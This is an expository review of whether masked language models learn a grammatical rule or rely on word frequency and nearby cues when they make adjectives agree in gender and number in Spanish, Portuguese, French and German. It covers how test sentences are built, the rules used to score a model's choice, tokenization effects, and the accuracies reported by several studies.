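# Gender and Number Agreement in Masked Language Models: Grammatical Rule or Word Frequency?

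## Agreement in four languages and the rival explanations of model success

Agreement requires the form of one word to match grammatical features of another, usually its gender or number. In Spanish, French, German and Portuguese, it extends to adjectives. In Spanish, for example, a red door is "roja", not "rojo", because "puerta" (door) is feminine. Masked language models, which are neural networks trained to fill in hidden words in ordinary text, usually predict the matching form too. Nobody gives them grammatical rules, and researchers disagree about what they learn. They may learn something close to the grammarian's rule. They may instead rely on memorized common word forms and word pairs, or on whichever neighbouring word happens to indicate the answer.

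### Controllers, targets and attractors

The word that sets the features is the controller, and the word whose form has to match is the target. Bacon and Regier (2019), in *Does BERT agree?*, took these terms from the linguist Greville Corbett for a study of 26 languages. Táboas García and Wanner (2025), in *Assessing the Agreement Competence of Large Language Models*, test models on Spanish sentences like this one:

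| Las | voluntarias | que | ayudaron | a | los | refugiados | cayeron | enfermas / *enfermos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the.F.PL | volunteer.F.PL | who | helped | to | the.M.PL | refugee.M.PL | fell | ill.F.PL / ill.M.PL |

The sentence means "The volunteers who helped the refugees fell ill." F stands for feminine, M for masculine and PL for plural, and the asterisk marks a form that is wrong here.

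The controller is "voluntarias" and the target is "enfermas". ("Las" is also a target, since the article has to match the noun.) The competing form is "enfermos", the same adjective with a masculine plural ending. The sentence is hard because "refugiados" is an attractor, meaning a noun other than the controller whose features favour the wrong form of the target, and it is closer to the adjective than "voluntarias" is. Both nouns and the verb are plural, so number doesn't show which noun the adjective agrees with. Meaning doesn't show it either, because refugees can fall ill as easily as volunteers can. Táboas García and Wanner chose attractors that made sense with the target wherever they could. Their easier version drops the relative clause, leaving "Las voluntarias cayeron enfermas", in which "voluntarias" is the only noun.

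An attributive adjective sits inside the noun phrase, as in "the red door", while a verb links a predicative adjective to its noun, as in "the door is red". "Enfermas" is predicative, though its verb is "fell" rather than "is". French inflects adjectives in both positions. Bacon and Regier give "les clés totalement cassées" (the completely broken keys) and "Les clés de la porte sont cassées" (the keys to the door are broken), both with the feminine plural "cassées". In the second example, "porte" is a mild attractor because it is feminine like "clés" but singular, so it can mislead only about number.

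English adjectives do not agree with nouns in gender or number. English verbs agree with their subjects, and words such as "this" and "these" agree with their nouns, but only in number. Researchers have done much of their testing on English verbs, and these experiments can show how a model handles number but provide no direct evidence about how it handles gender.

### What the noun fixes and what the speaker chooses

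Gender and number are quite different on a Spanish noun, although they look alike on an adjective. *Revisiting Masculine and Feminine Grammatical Gender in Spanish* gives the pair "La televisión es roja" (the TV is red) and "El teleférico es rojo" (the ski lift is red). The gender here comes with the word and reflects nothing about televisions or ski lifts, whereas number usually means something. *Disentangling bilingualism and developmental language disorder in the acquisition of Spanish articles* makes this distinction for inanimate nouns, treating gender as part of the vocabulary entry and number as a matter of quantity. Bordag, Opitz and Berulava (2026), in *Resolving conflicts during sentence processing in L1 and L2*, describe German in much the same way.

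Nouns for people are a partial exception. Zunino and Stetie (2026) point out in *The gender puzzle in Spanish* that most Spanish ones come in pairs, such as "maestro" for a male teacher and "maestra" for a female one. However, "persona" (person) is feminine whoever it refers to. "Voluntarias" belongs to such a pair, so the test sentence is about women. A mixed group would be "voluntarios", since the masculine is also the generic form.

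For both people and machines, number is easier than gender to learn from Spanish text. The plural adds -s or -es, which is recognizable even on an unfamiliar noun. Endings are a less complete guide to gender. *Using event-related potentials to track morphosyntactic development in second language learners* reports that about 99.8% of nouns in -o are masculine and 96.3% of nouns in -a are feminine, but these two endings cover only two thirds of the Spanish lexicon. The remaining third includes pairs like "noche" (night), which is feminine, and "coche" (car), which is masculine. A learner has to get the gender of such nouns from earlier encounters with them and with the articles and adjectives around them.

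Some German nouns also have the same form in the singular and plural, such as "Lehrer" ("teacher" or "teachers"). Bordag and colleagues use such nouns to study what readers do when only the article and the verb show the plural.

### The four systems

| | Spanish | Portuguese | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Attributive adjective matches | gender, number | gender, number | gender, number | gender, number, case; ending also depends on the article |
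| Predicative adjective matches | gender, number | gender, number | gender, number | nothing |
| Adjective can show gender in the plural | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Plural "the" | los / las | os / as | les | die, den or der, by case |

Agreement in Spanish and Portuguese is so similar that Táboas García and Wanner describe one set of tests for both, together with Italian. In one of their Portuguese examples, "O apartamento está vazio" (the apartment is empty), "vazio" is masculine singular to match "apartamento".

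Some adjectives have the same form in both genders. On its *Gender* page, Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates many languages under one scheme, shows Spanish "grande" (big) with a masculine noun in "un libro grande" and a feminine one in "una manzana grande". *Adjectives ending with mute -e don't change in the feminine in French*, a Lawless French lesson, explains that French adjectives whose masculine form ends in a silent -e, such as "rouge" (red) and "timide" (shy), stay the same in the feminine. These adjectives can't be used to test gender agreement because they have no competing form to choose by mistake, but they can still be used to test number. *Form and Function* makes that point about Italian, where "grande" (singular) and "grandi" (plural) distinguish number but not gender.

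Written French usually marks the feminine with an extra -e, which often makes no difference to pronunciation. "Nu" and "nue" (naked) sound the same, whereas the final t is silent in "candidat" but pronounced in "candidate"; both pairs come from Marsolier, Touraille and Allassonnière-Tang (2024), in *Vowel alternation with final i offers an easy-to-learn morphological option*. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026), a study of speech models, chose Spanish over French partly because the French feminine ending is often inaudible. A model that reads text receives "nu" and "nue" as different strings, so their identical pronunciation does not affect it directly. It may affect the model indirectly, since people who spell by ear plausibly leave out some of these endings, and their mistakes then become training text.

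German differs from the other three languages because the ending of an attributive adjective depends not only on the noun's gender and number but also on its case (which reflects the noun's role in the sentence) and on the preceding article. "A red car" is "ein roter Wagen", but "the red car" is "der rote Wagen". "Ein" is the same before masculine and neuter nouns, so the adjective has to mark the gender, whereas "der" already marks it. *Online-Processing of Grammatical Gender in Noun-Phrase Decoding* (Cholewa, Neitzel and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of both patterns. After "ein", cheese is "gelber" (yellow) and a dress is "gelbes". After the definite article, a button, a card and a dress are all "gelbe", although the nouns have three different genders. The adjective therefore has no competing gender form after the definite article when the phrase is the subject. When the phrase is the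 object, the masculine form differs again, as in "den gelben Knopf" and "die gelbe Karte".

German predicative adjectives take no endings. A German version of the volunteers sentence would use "krank" (ill) for both women and men, so it could not test gender agreement. Plurals don't show gender either, because all three genders share one set of articles and adjective endings. A test of gender in German therefore has to use the singular, with either articles or attributive adjectives in contexts where their endings depend on gender.

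The articles have a complication of their own. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, set out the singular forms of "the", and *Why do He and She Disagree* has the plural ones:

| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine | Plural, all genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | der | das | die | die |
| Accusative | den | das | die | die |
| Dative | dem | dem | der | den |
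| Genitive | des | des | der | der |

The German definite article has only six forms for sixteen combinations of case, gender and number, so one form often serves several grammatical functions, which linguists call syncretism. "Der" can introduce a masculine subject or a feminine noun in the dative. The noun itself rarely helps to tell them apart because case is mostly visible on the article alone, according to Universal Dependencies' *UD for German*. Drechsel and colleagues chose to test the singular articles because of this overlap. A model that gets "der" right in both places could be applying a rule about gender and case, or it could have learned two unrelated sets of contexts for one very common word.

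### How a masked language model learns

BERT, the best-known masked language model, dates from 2018. To train it, a program hides some of the words in ordinary text, and the model gives a probability to every item in its vocabulary for each gap. The program then adjusts the model's internal weights slightly so that the hidden word would get a higher probability next time, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. Bacon and Regier equate this exercise with the cloze test, a fill-in-the-gap task that goes back to 1953.

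When the gap is in "Las voluntarias cayeron ___", training gives the model the missing word, "enfermas", but no label marking it as an adjective or as feminine. The model can learn to use any cue that improves its predictions, including the topic and word frequency. To study agreement, researchers either hide the target and compare the probabilities of the matching and competing forms or, as Bacon and Regier did, hide the controller and see which nouns the model predicts.

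A decoder-only model such as GPT predicts each word from the words before it, while a masked model also uses the words after it. This matters a great deal for articles, because a German article comes before the noun that decides its form, and the words before the article do not normally settle the choice. To include decoder-only models, Drechsel and colleagues had to add a classifier that could use the words on both sides.

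Access to the words on both sides of the gap also makes it harder to tell what a masked model relied on. When "roja" is hidden in "La televisión es roja", a model that doesn't know the gender of "televisión" could still infer the feminine from "la". A second adjective after the gap, as in "enfermas y cansadas" (ill and tired), would also reveal the answer. Bacon and Regier list this among the limitations of their own test, because the article in a French phrase could still show the number of the noun they hid.

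People also use an article's gender to narrow down which noun will follow. Cholewa and colleagues describe an experiment in which French adults had to click on a button ("le bouton") in a set of pictures that also contained a bottle ("la bouteille"). Although the two nouns begin alike, after the singular "le" participants looked at the bottle no more than at the unrelated pictures. After "les boutons" they did look at it more, because "les" is the same for both genders. French plurals with "les" are therefore a somewhat stricter test of a model than Spanish plurals with "las", because "las" already shows the gender that the model should get from the noun.

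### Rule, stored frequencies or nearby cues

Drechsel and colleagues contrast the hypothesis that the model uses abstract grammatical rules, which it represents internally, with the hypothesis that it has memorised surface associations and does not use the rules. The second hypothesis includes different strategies, such as remembering that two words often occur together and copying the gender of the nearest noun. These are worth distinguishing because they fail in different cases.

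If the model has a rule, it would use the structure of the sentence to find "voluntarias", identify it as feminine and plural, and favour feminine plural adjectives in the gap, whichever adjective the meaning calls for. The particular words should then matter little. The model should stay accurate on adjectives that are rare in the training text, in sentences that are grammatical but meaningless, and when a relative clause containing an attractor separates the noun from the adjective. After learning from a single article that an unfamiliar noun is feminine, it should also produce feminine adjectives that it has never seen beside that noun.

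A model that relies on stored frequencies has no category "feminine". It gets "puerta abierta" (open door) right because that phrase is very common in its training data and "puerta abierto" is very rare. For an unusual pairing it has little evidence, so it should tend to predict whichever form of the adjective is more common overall. Its errors should therefore depend on frequency. Meaningless sentences should substantially reduce its accuracy, since nobody has written those word combinations before. An attractor should cause errors mainly when it often appears with the competing form.

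Relying on nearby cues produces a different pattern of errors. The simplest such strategy is to match the nearest noun, which gets "Las voluntarias cayeron enfermas" right but fails when the refugees are mentioned between the subject and the adjective. Rare or nonsense words should not lower its accuracy, provided the endings are visible. A variant copies the noun's final vowel, which works for "puerta" but fails on "problema" (problem), a masculine noun ending in -a, unless an article indicates the gender. Any strategy of this kind should do worse when a cue is misleading or the helpful cue is removed.

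All three explanations predict the same answer on the easy sentences that make up most ordinary text, so a high score on those sentences is little evidence for one explanation over the others. After testing 25 models, Táboas García and Wanner suspected that the models depend more on "frequent patterns and shallow heuristics" than on robust syntactic relations, a description that covers both the second and third explanations.

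The explanations can also be true at once. A gender rule depends on memory, because the model must have stored that "noche" is feminine before it can match other words to it. Training favours whatever improves the model's guesses, so it could still favour tracking word frequencies in a model that had learned the rule.

In an invented example, "enfermos" is four times as common as "enfermas" in the training text, and the structure of the sentence favors the feminine by ten to one. Models add up internal scores before turning them into probabilities, which amounts to multiplying odds, so "enfermas" is favored by 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%. If an attractor weakens the structural evidence to three to one, the odds drop to 0.75 to 1 and the wrong form becomes more likely. For an adjective with two equally common forms, the same attractor would leave the correct form favored by three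 to one. This imaginary model uses structure in every sentence, but its mistakes occur when the correct form is the rarer one and an attractor is present, as the rival explanations would also predict.

Human readers make similar errors. Bordag and colleagues cite experiments in which readers sometimes accepted wrong agreement when a misleading plural noun was present, though they presumably knew the rule for number. An error beside an attractor is evidence that the attractor had some influence, but it is far from enough to show that the rule was absent.

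## How a model's choice of form is scored

For each gap, a masked language model assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of items. Researchers need a rule for turning these probabilities into a score for agreement, and the same probabilities can count as a success under one rule and a failure under another.

### The two-form test

The standard test is older than BERT. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, introduced it for number agreement between English subjects and verbs. They tested LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word. They took sentences from Wikipedia, stopped the network just before a present-tense verb and compared the probabilities of the verb's singular and plural forms. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the network was right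 if "are" had a higher probability than "is". They also considered adding up the probabilities of all singular verbs and all plural verbs, but expected trouble from words that belong to more than one part of speech. ("Plays" is a singular verb but also a plural noun.)

An LSTM tested this way has only the words before the verb to go on. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, adapted the test to BERT by supplying the whole sentence with just the verb hidden. For a Spanish adjective, the procedure looks like this:

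1. Take a sentence in which only one form of the adjective is grammatical, such as "Las voluntarias que ayudaron a los refugiados cayeron enfermas" (the volunteers who helped the refugees fell ill).
2. Replace "enfermas" with the marker that stands for a hidden word in training.
3. Run the model and read off the probabilities of "enfermas" and of the competing form, "enfermos", at the gap.
4. Count the sentence as correct if "enfermas" has the higher probability.

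Both forms have the same stem and meaning, so the choice between them depends little on whether the model assigns a high probability to words about illness. "Enfermas" could have a probability of one in ten thousand and still count as the model's choice, as long as the other form's probability is lower.

### Scoring rules

If p(w) is the probability of word w at the gap, the two-form test gives each sentence this score:

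score = 1 if p(correct) > p(competing), otherwise 0

The average over all sentences is the accuracy, and random guessing gets 50%.

Táboas García and Wanner object that this rule treats a narrow win and an overwhelming one alike. They use a graded score instead:

score = (1/n) × Σ p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(wrongᵢ))

The sum runs over the n wrong forms of the word. With one wrong form, a score of 0.5 means that the model gives both forms equal probability, and 0.9 means that it gives the correct form nine times the probability of the wrong one. Other researchers report the difference in logarithms, ln p(correct) − ln p(competing). Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, compute it for whole sentences as a measure of certainty. For a single pair, the log difference and the graded score can be calculated from each other, but the log difference has no upper limit,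 so a few very confident choices can dominate an average.

Bacon and Regier had a different worry. The hidden word might beat its competing form because it is more frequent, or because its meaning suits the neighbouring words. They therefore brought in many other words:

correct if mean p(all correct words) > mean p(all incorrect words)

Correct and incorrect words are all the same part of speech as the hidden word, but correct words have exactly the same features as it, while incorrect words differ in at least one. Bacon and Regier skipped sentences with fewer than ten candidate words in either group. They used an average of 1,468 candidate words per sentence, compared with Goldberg's two.

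Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, also enlarged the set of words, but kept each English verb paired with its own competing form. Their equally weighted score is the accuracy of the two-form test over a long list of verbs. Their model-weighted score counts likely verbs more heavily:

score = Σ p(correct) / Σ (p(correct) + p(competing))

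The model-weighted score is the chance that a form drawn from the model's own predictions is correct, given that it belongs to a verb on the list. It is a better guide to what the model would write, while the equally weighted score is a better guide to whether the model can inflect any verb.

The table below gives invented probabilities for three adjectives in the gap after "Las voluntarias que ayudaron a los refugiados cayeron".

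| Adjective | Feminine plural (correct) | Masculine plural | Feminine singular | Masculine singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ill | enfermas 0.040 | enfermos 0.036 | enferma 0.004 | enfermo 0.001 |
| wounded | heridas 0.010 | heridos 0.060 | herida 0.001 | herido 0.002 |
| exhausted | agotadas 0.010 | agotados 0.014 | agotada 0.001 | agotado 0.001 |

The rules turn these numbers into quite different results:

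| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-form test on "enfermas" | 0.040 > 0.036 | correct |
| Graded score, "enfermos" as the only wrong form | 0.040 / 0.076 | 0.53 |
| Graded score, all three wrong forms | mean of 0.526, 0.909 and 0.976 | 0.80 |
| All correct words against all incorrect words | 0.060/3 = 0.020 > 0.120/9 = 0.013 | correct |
| Equally weighted, plural forms | 1 adjective of 3 | 0.33 |
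| Model-weighted, plural forms | 0.060 / 0.170 | 0.35 |

This imaginary model would write a masculine plural nearly twice as often as a feminine one, yet it passes the two-form test on "enfermas". It also passes Bacon and Regier's test, because the six singular forms are so improbable that they lower the average for incorrect words. If only the masculine plurals counted as incorrect, the model would fail, with an average of 0.020 for the correct words and 0.037 for the incorrect ones. Averaging over many words reduces the influence of particular ones but doesn't remove it, since "heridos", a likely word, alone supplies half of the total for incorrect words.

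The singular forms also raise the graded score from 0.53 to 0.80. Táboas García and Wanner's basic tests of predicative adjectives use three wrong forms, but the versions with an attractor use only one. A model could therefore score lower on the attractor versions partly because they leave out the easy comparisons.

### Which word to hide, and what gives it away

Bacon and Regier always hid the noun, whether it agreed with an article, an adjective or a verb, so that they could use the same candidate words for every type of agreement. For gender, this changes what the model needs to know. When the adjective is hidden in "La puerta está ___" (the door is ___), the model has to choose an ending that agrees with "puerta". When the noun is hidden instead, the adjective's ending already shows the gender, and any feminine noun will do. The two-form test also can't be used for the gender of most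 nouns, since a noun like "puerta" has no masculine form. Bacon and Regier planned to hide each word in turn in later work.

Arnett, Rivière and colleagues (2024), in *Different Tokenization Schemes Lead to Comparable Performance in Spanish Number Agreement*, hid the article instead. They gave BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, a gap and a noun such as "mujeres" (women), so only the noun indicated the number. They then compared the plural and singular articles.

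A full sentence can contain several clues to the correct form. Goldberg dropped the sentences with "is" and "are" from two of his three test sets because the words after these verbs often show the number. In "The women ___ doctors", for example, "doctors" points to "are" even if a model ignores the subject. Accuracy was generally a little higher when such sentences were included. In the Spanish volunteers sentence, "las" shows both gender and number, and the verb "cayeron" shows number.

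*Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models* (Pérez-Mayos, Táboas García and colleagues, 2021) left out the noun's article for this reason when testing attributive adjectives. In "La tienda vende discos usados" (the shop sells used records), only "discos" shows which of the four forms of "usado" is right. However, "discos" and "usados" both end in -os, so a model that copied the ending would pass. "Coches usados" (used cars) would be a stricter test of gender, because the ending of "coches" doesn't show it.

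Pérez-Mayos and colleagues also hid everything after the target, which removes any clue on the right. But BERT then works in conditions unlike its training, where most of the words around a gap are visible. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, left this kind of masking out of their main comparison because BERT is known to generate poor text under it. A low score from such a test may therefore reflect the masking more than the model's handling of agreement.

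### Words split into several tokens

No model of this kind has every word in its vocabulary, so a program called a tokenizer splits the missing words into pieces. A token is either a whole word or one of these pieces. Arnett and colleagues give examples from BETO: "mujeres" is one token, "naranjas" (oranges) is "naranja" plus "s", and "neuronas" (neurons) is "neuro" plus "nas". A gap holds one token, so the model's output for that gap does not directly give the probability of a two-token form, which the two-form test needs.

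One solution is to score the whole sentence. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, hide each token in turn, leave all the others visible and add up the logarithms of the probabilities:

pseudo-log-likelihood = Σ log p(token | all other tokens)

The sum is called a "pseudo-log-likelihood" because it is not the logarithm of a true sentence probability. The researcher calculates it for both sentences in a minimal pair and checks whether the grammatical sentence scores higher.

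Kauf and Ivanova found that this method greatly overrates split words. BERT's tokenizer cuts "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". Even where a souvenir is unexpected, "so" is easy to guess with "uven" and "ir" in plain view. Their correction hides the token together with any later tokens of the same word:

corrected score = Σ log p(token | all other words, earlier tokens of the same word)

The choice between the original and corrected scoring methods could reverse a result on agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tokenizer splits the correct form "agotadas" into two tokens but keeps "agotados" whole, and that "agotados" has a probability of 0.03. Under the original method, each half of "agotadas" might get 0.9 because the other half is visible, for a product of 0.81. Under the corrected method, the first half might get 0.02 and the second 0.9, for a product of 0.018. The model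 would then pass under the original method but fail under the corrected one.

On BLiMP, a large set of English minimal pairs, the correction raised overall accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points in the four models that Kauf and Ivanova tried. Hiding all of a word's tokens every time gave lower accuracy than the correction, probably because it penalizes split words too heavily. Táboas García and Wanner used the corrected method for their masked models. Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge that the method still has a weakness, because the number of gaps fixes the number of tokens in the word. A one-token form and a two-token form are therefore never scored on quite the same gap.

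Decoder-only models predict a word's tokens in order, so they don't see the later tokens when predicting the earlier ones. Jumelet and colleagues tested such models on the agreement of subjects with verbs and participles in 101 languages, and found that they still made more mistakes when the correct form had more tokens than the wrong one. Some of this effect may come from word frequency, since tokenizers tend to keep common words whole.

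Splitting a word into tokens matters less when the word is the controller and stays visible. BETO chose the right article for at least 96% of plural nouns, no matter how Arnett and colleagues split them.

### Tests limited to whole words

The simpler solution is to leave split words out. Goldberg discarded every pair in which either verb form was not a single token. This removed 23,368 of the 152,300 pairs, including all those with "swims" or "admires", from a set that Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen had built from templates. Newman and colleagues started with 3,562 English verbs and could use only 980 of them with one version of BERT.

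The words that remain are mostly common ones. In Spanish, Arnett and colleagues found that plurals with their own token were significantly more frequent in a corpus of speech than plurals that BETO's tokenizer splits. A model that scores well on common words may not do so on rare ones. Even among the English verbs that Newman and colleagues kept, scores fell by up to 40% on verbs to which the models gave a low probability in the sentence.

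For gender, requiring both forms of an adjective to be whole tokens probably also tends to exclude adjectives with one common form and one rare form. A model that relied on frequency would make most of its mistakes on those adjectives.

### Balance between genders

If 70% of the correct answers in a test are masculine, a model that always chooses the masculine scores 70%. Linzen and colleagues had this problem with number because 68% of the subjects in their corpus were singular. *Does BERT really agree?* (Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau, 2022) used equal proportions of singular and plural so that chance accuracy would be 50%. Táboas García and Wanner balanced every feature they tested. They also included female lawyers and male nurses alongside more stereotypical examples, so that a model could not do well on gender by relying on stereotypes alone.

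Jumelet and colleagues drew their sentences from existing corpora, where they could not control the proportions in advance. They kept at most 100 pairs for each condition, such as singular subjects that precede the verb, and made pairs with unusual features more likely to enter the sample:

probability of selection ∝ 1 / (P(feature₁) × P(feature₂) × …)

P is the share of pairs with a given feature. The features include the particular subject and verb, the distance between them and the presence of attractors, so a few common verbs cannot make up most of the test.

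A test needs a separate score for each gender, even when it has equal numbers of masculine and feminine sentences. A model that always chose the masculine would score 50% overall, the same as one that guessed at random, but it would get every masculine sentence right and every feminine one wrong.

### Separating a rule from frequency

The two-form test controls for how common an adjective is overall, because both candidates are forms of that adjective, but not for how common one form is relative to the other. If 80% of an adjective's uses are masculine, a model that always chose the more common form would be right about 80% of the time on sentences sampled from ordinary text, without any information about the nouns' gender. Memorized phrases and nearby cues would raise accuracy further. For English verbs, Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the nouns that preceded the verb, and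 it predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, explain that the nearest preceding noun is usually the head of the subject, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model can identify the subject.

Scoring the same adjective in both feminine and masculine sentences helps separate the effect of frequency from that of structure. In the earlier invented example, a tenfold advantage from structure and a fourfold disadvantage from frequency gave "enfermas" odds of 2.5 to 1 in a feminine sentence. In a matching masculine sentence, both effects would favor "enfermos", giving it odds of 40 to 1. Multiplying 2.5 by 40 gives 100, whose square root is the tenfold effect of structure. Dividing 40 by 2.5 gives 16, whose square root is the fourfold effect of frequency. The calculation assumes that frequency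 has the same effect in both sentences, which may not be true of real models.

It also doesn't rule out that the model remembers phrases, since "voluntarias enfermas" and "voluntarios enfermos" could both be familiar. To rule this out, Lasri and colleagues replaced the words of English sentences with random words of the same class. Attractors test whether a model is matching the nearest noun.

As another control, White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, rebuilt all 67 types of BLiMP pair with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands. In the decoder-only models they tested, rare English words made sentences much less probable but lowered overall accuracy by less than three percentage points. This is good evidence against a heavy dependence on common words, but it concerns absolute frequency. The rarest band covers a tenfold range, so one form could be almost ten times as common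 as its competing form and still fall in the same band.

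## Accuracy on corpus sentences and on sentences written by linguists

Researchers can take test sentences from existing text or write their own. Existing text provides very large tests of ordinary language, but these can contain unwanted cues. Writing sentences is slow, so those tests are much smaller, but researchers can balance the genders and leave such cues out. Masked models have done well on both kinds of test. Many of the published scores combine gender with number, or adjectives with verbs, so they are weaker evidence about adjectives than they appear.

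### Sentences from corpora

In 2019, soon after BERT appeared, Bacon and Regier searched the grammatically annotated text of Universal Dependencies and found 980,889 pairs of agreeing words in 26 languages. These included 117,769 pairs in French and 47,038 in Portuguese, but none in Spanish or German. They hid the noun in each pair and checked whether BERT gave higher probability to nouns with the right features, which it did in 94.3% of cases. They used an English model for English and multilingual BERT (mBERT), a single model trained on Wikipedia in about a hundred languages, for the rest.

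Accuracy was above 90% for each of the four types of agreement. It was highest for determiners (articles and words like "this") and attributive adjectives, and lower for verbs and predicative adjectives, which are typically further from the noun. Determiners and attributive adjectives make up 71% of the items and predicative adjectives less than 3%, so the overall figure mostly reflects the easier types. Accuracy was above 90% in most languages but much lower in a handful. Bacon and Regier warn against ranking the languages, because each was tested on different sentences, and the Basque ones, for example, may be harder than the Portuguese ones.

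The 94.3% result is good evidence that BERT tracks some feature of the missing noun, but it doesn't show whether BERT tracks gender, number or both. In "les ___ cassées" (the broken ___), a model that used only number, which "les" already shows, would pass because it would give singular nouns low probabilities, lowering the average for the incorrect words. A model that used only gender could pass in the same way.

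Jumelet and colleagues also start from Universal Dependencies, but they alter the target instead of hiding the controller. Their program finds a subject and its verb in a real sentence, then swaps the verb for a form with the wrong number, gender or person. The resulting dataset, MultiBLiMP, contains 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages. A mismatch is not always an error. In Turkish, for example, plural subjects usually take a singular verb, even though the verb has a plural form. To exclude such cases, the researchers first counted how often subjects and verbs matched in the annotated text for each language, and dropped any type of agreement whose rate was significantly below 90%.

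MultiBLiMP has no pairs that test adjectives, and the models Jumelet and colleagues tested on it are decoder-only. The closest it comes to adjectives is participles, such as "tombée" in French "la fille est tombée" (the girl fell), which has the same feminine -e as many adjectives. The table gives the overall percentage accuracy of four kinds of model. Llama3 and Gemma3 are large multilingual models, EuroLLM focuses on European languages, and Goldfish is a series of small models, each trained on at most a gigabyte of text in one language.

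| Model | French | German | Portuguese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 99.1 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 97.7 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 99.1 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 |
| Goldfish | 98.5 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 96.1 |

These scores leave little room for improvement. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how models learn to translate, describes MultiBLiMP as "fairly simple", because even Goldfish models with 125 million parameters average 95.8% across European languages.

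The scores also mostly measure agreement in number and person. German verbs and predicative participles don't show gender, so the German scores can't be evidence about it. In the other three languages, only the participles can show gender, and some of the participle pairs don't depend on the subject. One of the published Spanish examples is "Ninguno de los dos escritores ha colaborado en los guiones" (neither of the two writers has worked on the scripts), with "colaborados" as the wrong form. A Spanish participle after "ha" ends in -o whatever the subject is, so a model could get this pair right by learning that rule alone.

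Corpus sentences have another weakness when the test compares whole sentences. The grammatical sentence comes from published text, so the model may have been trained on it, while the ungrammatical one is new because a program generated it. Memorizing the original would therefore raise the model's score, and neither balancing the genders nor adding more sentences removes this advantage.

### Sentences written for the test

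Linguists wrote every sentence that Táboas García and Wanner used, so no model should have seen them before. The collection has more than 5,000 examples in Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Russian. Four of its sets test adjectives or participles in Spanish and Portuguese:

| Target | Example | Sentences per language |
|---|---|---|
| Attributive adjective | La tienda vende discos usados (the shop sells used records) | 24 |
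| Adjective after "be" or a similar verb | O apartamento está vazio (the apartment is empty) | 32 |
| Predicative complement | El conserje dejó la puerta abierta (the janitor left the door open) | 32 |
| Passive participle | Os livros têm sido publicados (the books have been published) | 24 |

Each sentence comes with its wrong forms, and all of the sets except the first also have versions with an attractor. Other sets cover articles and verbs. Táboas García and Wanner tested 25 models, including these:

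| Model | Type | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BETO | masked, Spanish only | 0.913 | |
| RoBERTa-BNE | masked, Spanish only | 0.917 | |
| BERTimbau | masked, Portuguese only | | 0.945 |
| mBERT | masked, multilingual | 0.795 | 0.806 |
| XLM-R | masked, multilingual | 0.834 | 0.839 |
| GPT2-Spanish | decoder-only, Spanish only | 0.922 | |
| Tucano-160M | decoder-only, Portuguese only | | 0.897 |
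| Bloom-7B | decoder-only, multilingual | 0.960 | 0.938 |
| Salamandra-7B | decoder-only, multilingual | 0.953 | 0.944 |

These graded scores are averaged over all the sets, including verbs, so they aren't scores for adjectives alone. Still, a model with no information about the nouns would do badly on sentences with balanced genders and numbers, and the best masked models score well above 0.5, the value that indicates no preference.

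Models trained on far more text were not consistently more accurate. GPT2-Spanish, trained on 11.5 gigabytes, scored almost the same as RoBERTa-BNE, trained on 570. BERTimbau beat Tucano with about 3% as much text. If the models mainly stored particular phrases, much more text should help. But this is only weak evidence against the frequency explanation, because the models also differ in architecture and text quality. Táboas García and Wanner suspect that well-edited text, such as books and news articles, helps with agreement, but they did not test this.

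Compressed models generally did worse. A reduced version of BERTimbau scored 0.513, about what a model with no preference would get. The reduced version of BETO scored 0.770.

Garcia and Crespo-Otero (2022) separately test gender agreement in *A targeted assessment of the syntactic abilities of Transformer models for Galician-Portuguese*. Galician is so close to Portuguese that many linguists treat the two as one language with different spellings. In a typical sentence, "Os rapazes que jogavam com as raparigas são altos" (the boys who played with the girls are tall), the model has to choose between masculine "altos" and feminine "altas".

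The researchers used 23 Portuguese and 22 Galician adjectives, keeping only those whose forms were whole tokens in every model. For each adjective, they varied the subject's gender and number, used three different subject nouns, and made short and long versions with and without an attractor. This gave 2,304 Portuguese and 2,112 Galician sentences. The attractor always had the same number as the subject, because otherwise the plural verb "são" would have shown which noun was the subject.

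The results below are ordinary accuracies. The number test used different sentences, in which the hidden word was a verb.

| Language | Model | Gender (adjective) | Number (verb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | BERTimbau, large | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Portuguese | BERTimbau, base | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Portuguese | mBERT | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Galician | BERT, base | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Galician | BERT, small | 0.97 | 0.95 |
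| Galician | mBERT | 0.94 | 0.80 |

This is better evidence about gender than any of the corpus results. The two candidate forms differ only in gender, and always choosing the masculine would score about 0.50, so the models clearly use something in the sentence that shows the subject's gender. That could be the article "os" or the noun, and nouns for people, such as "menino" (boy) and "menina" (girl), have very regular endings. The test also covers only common adjectives, and each appears in about a hundred sentences, so the 2,304 sentences are much less varied than one would expect from so many.

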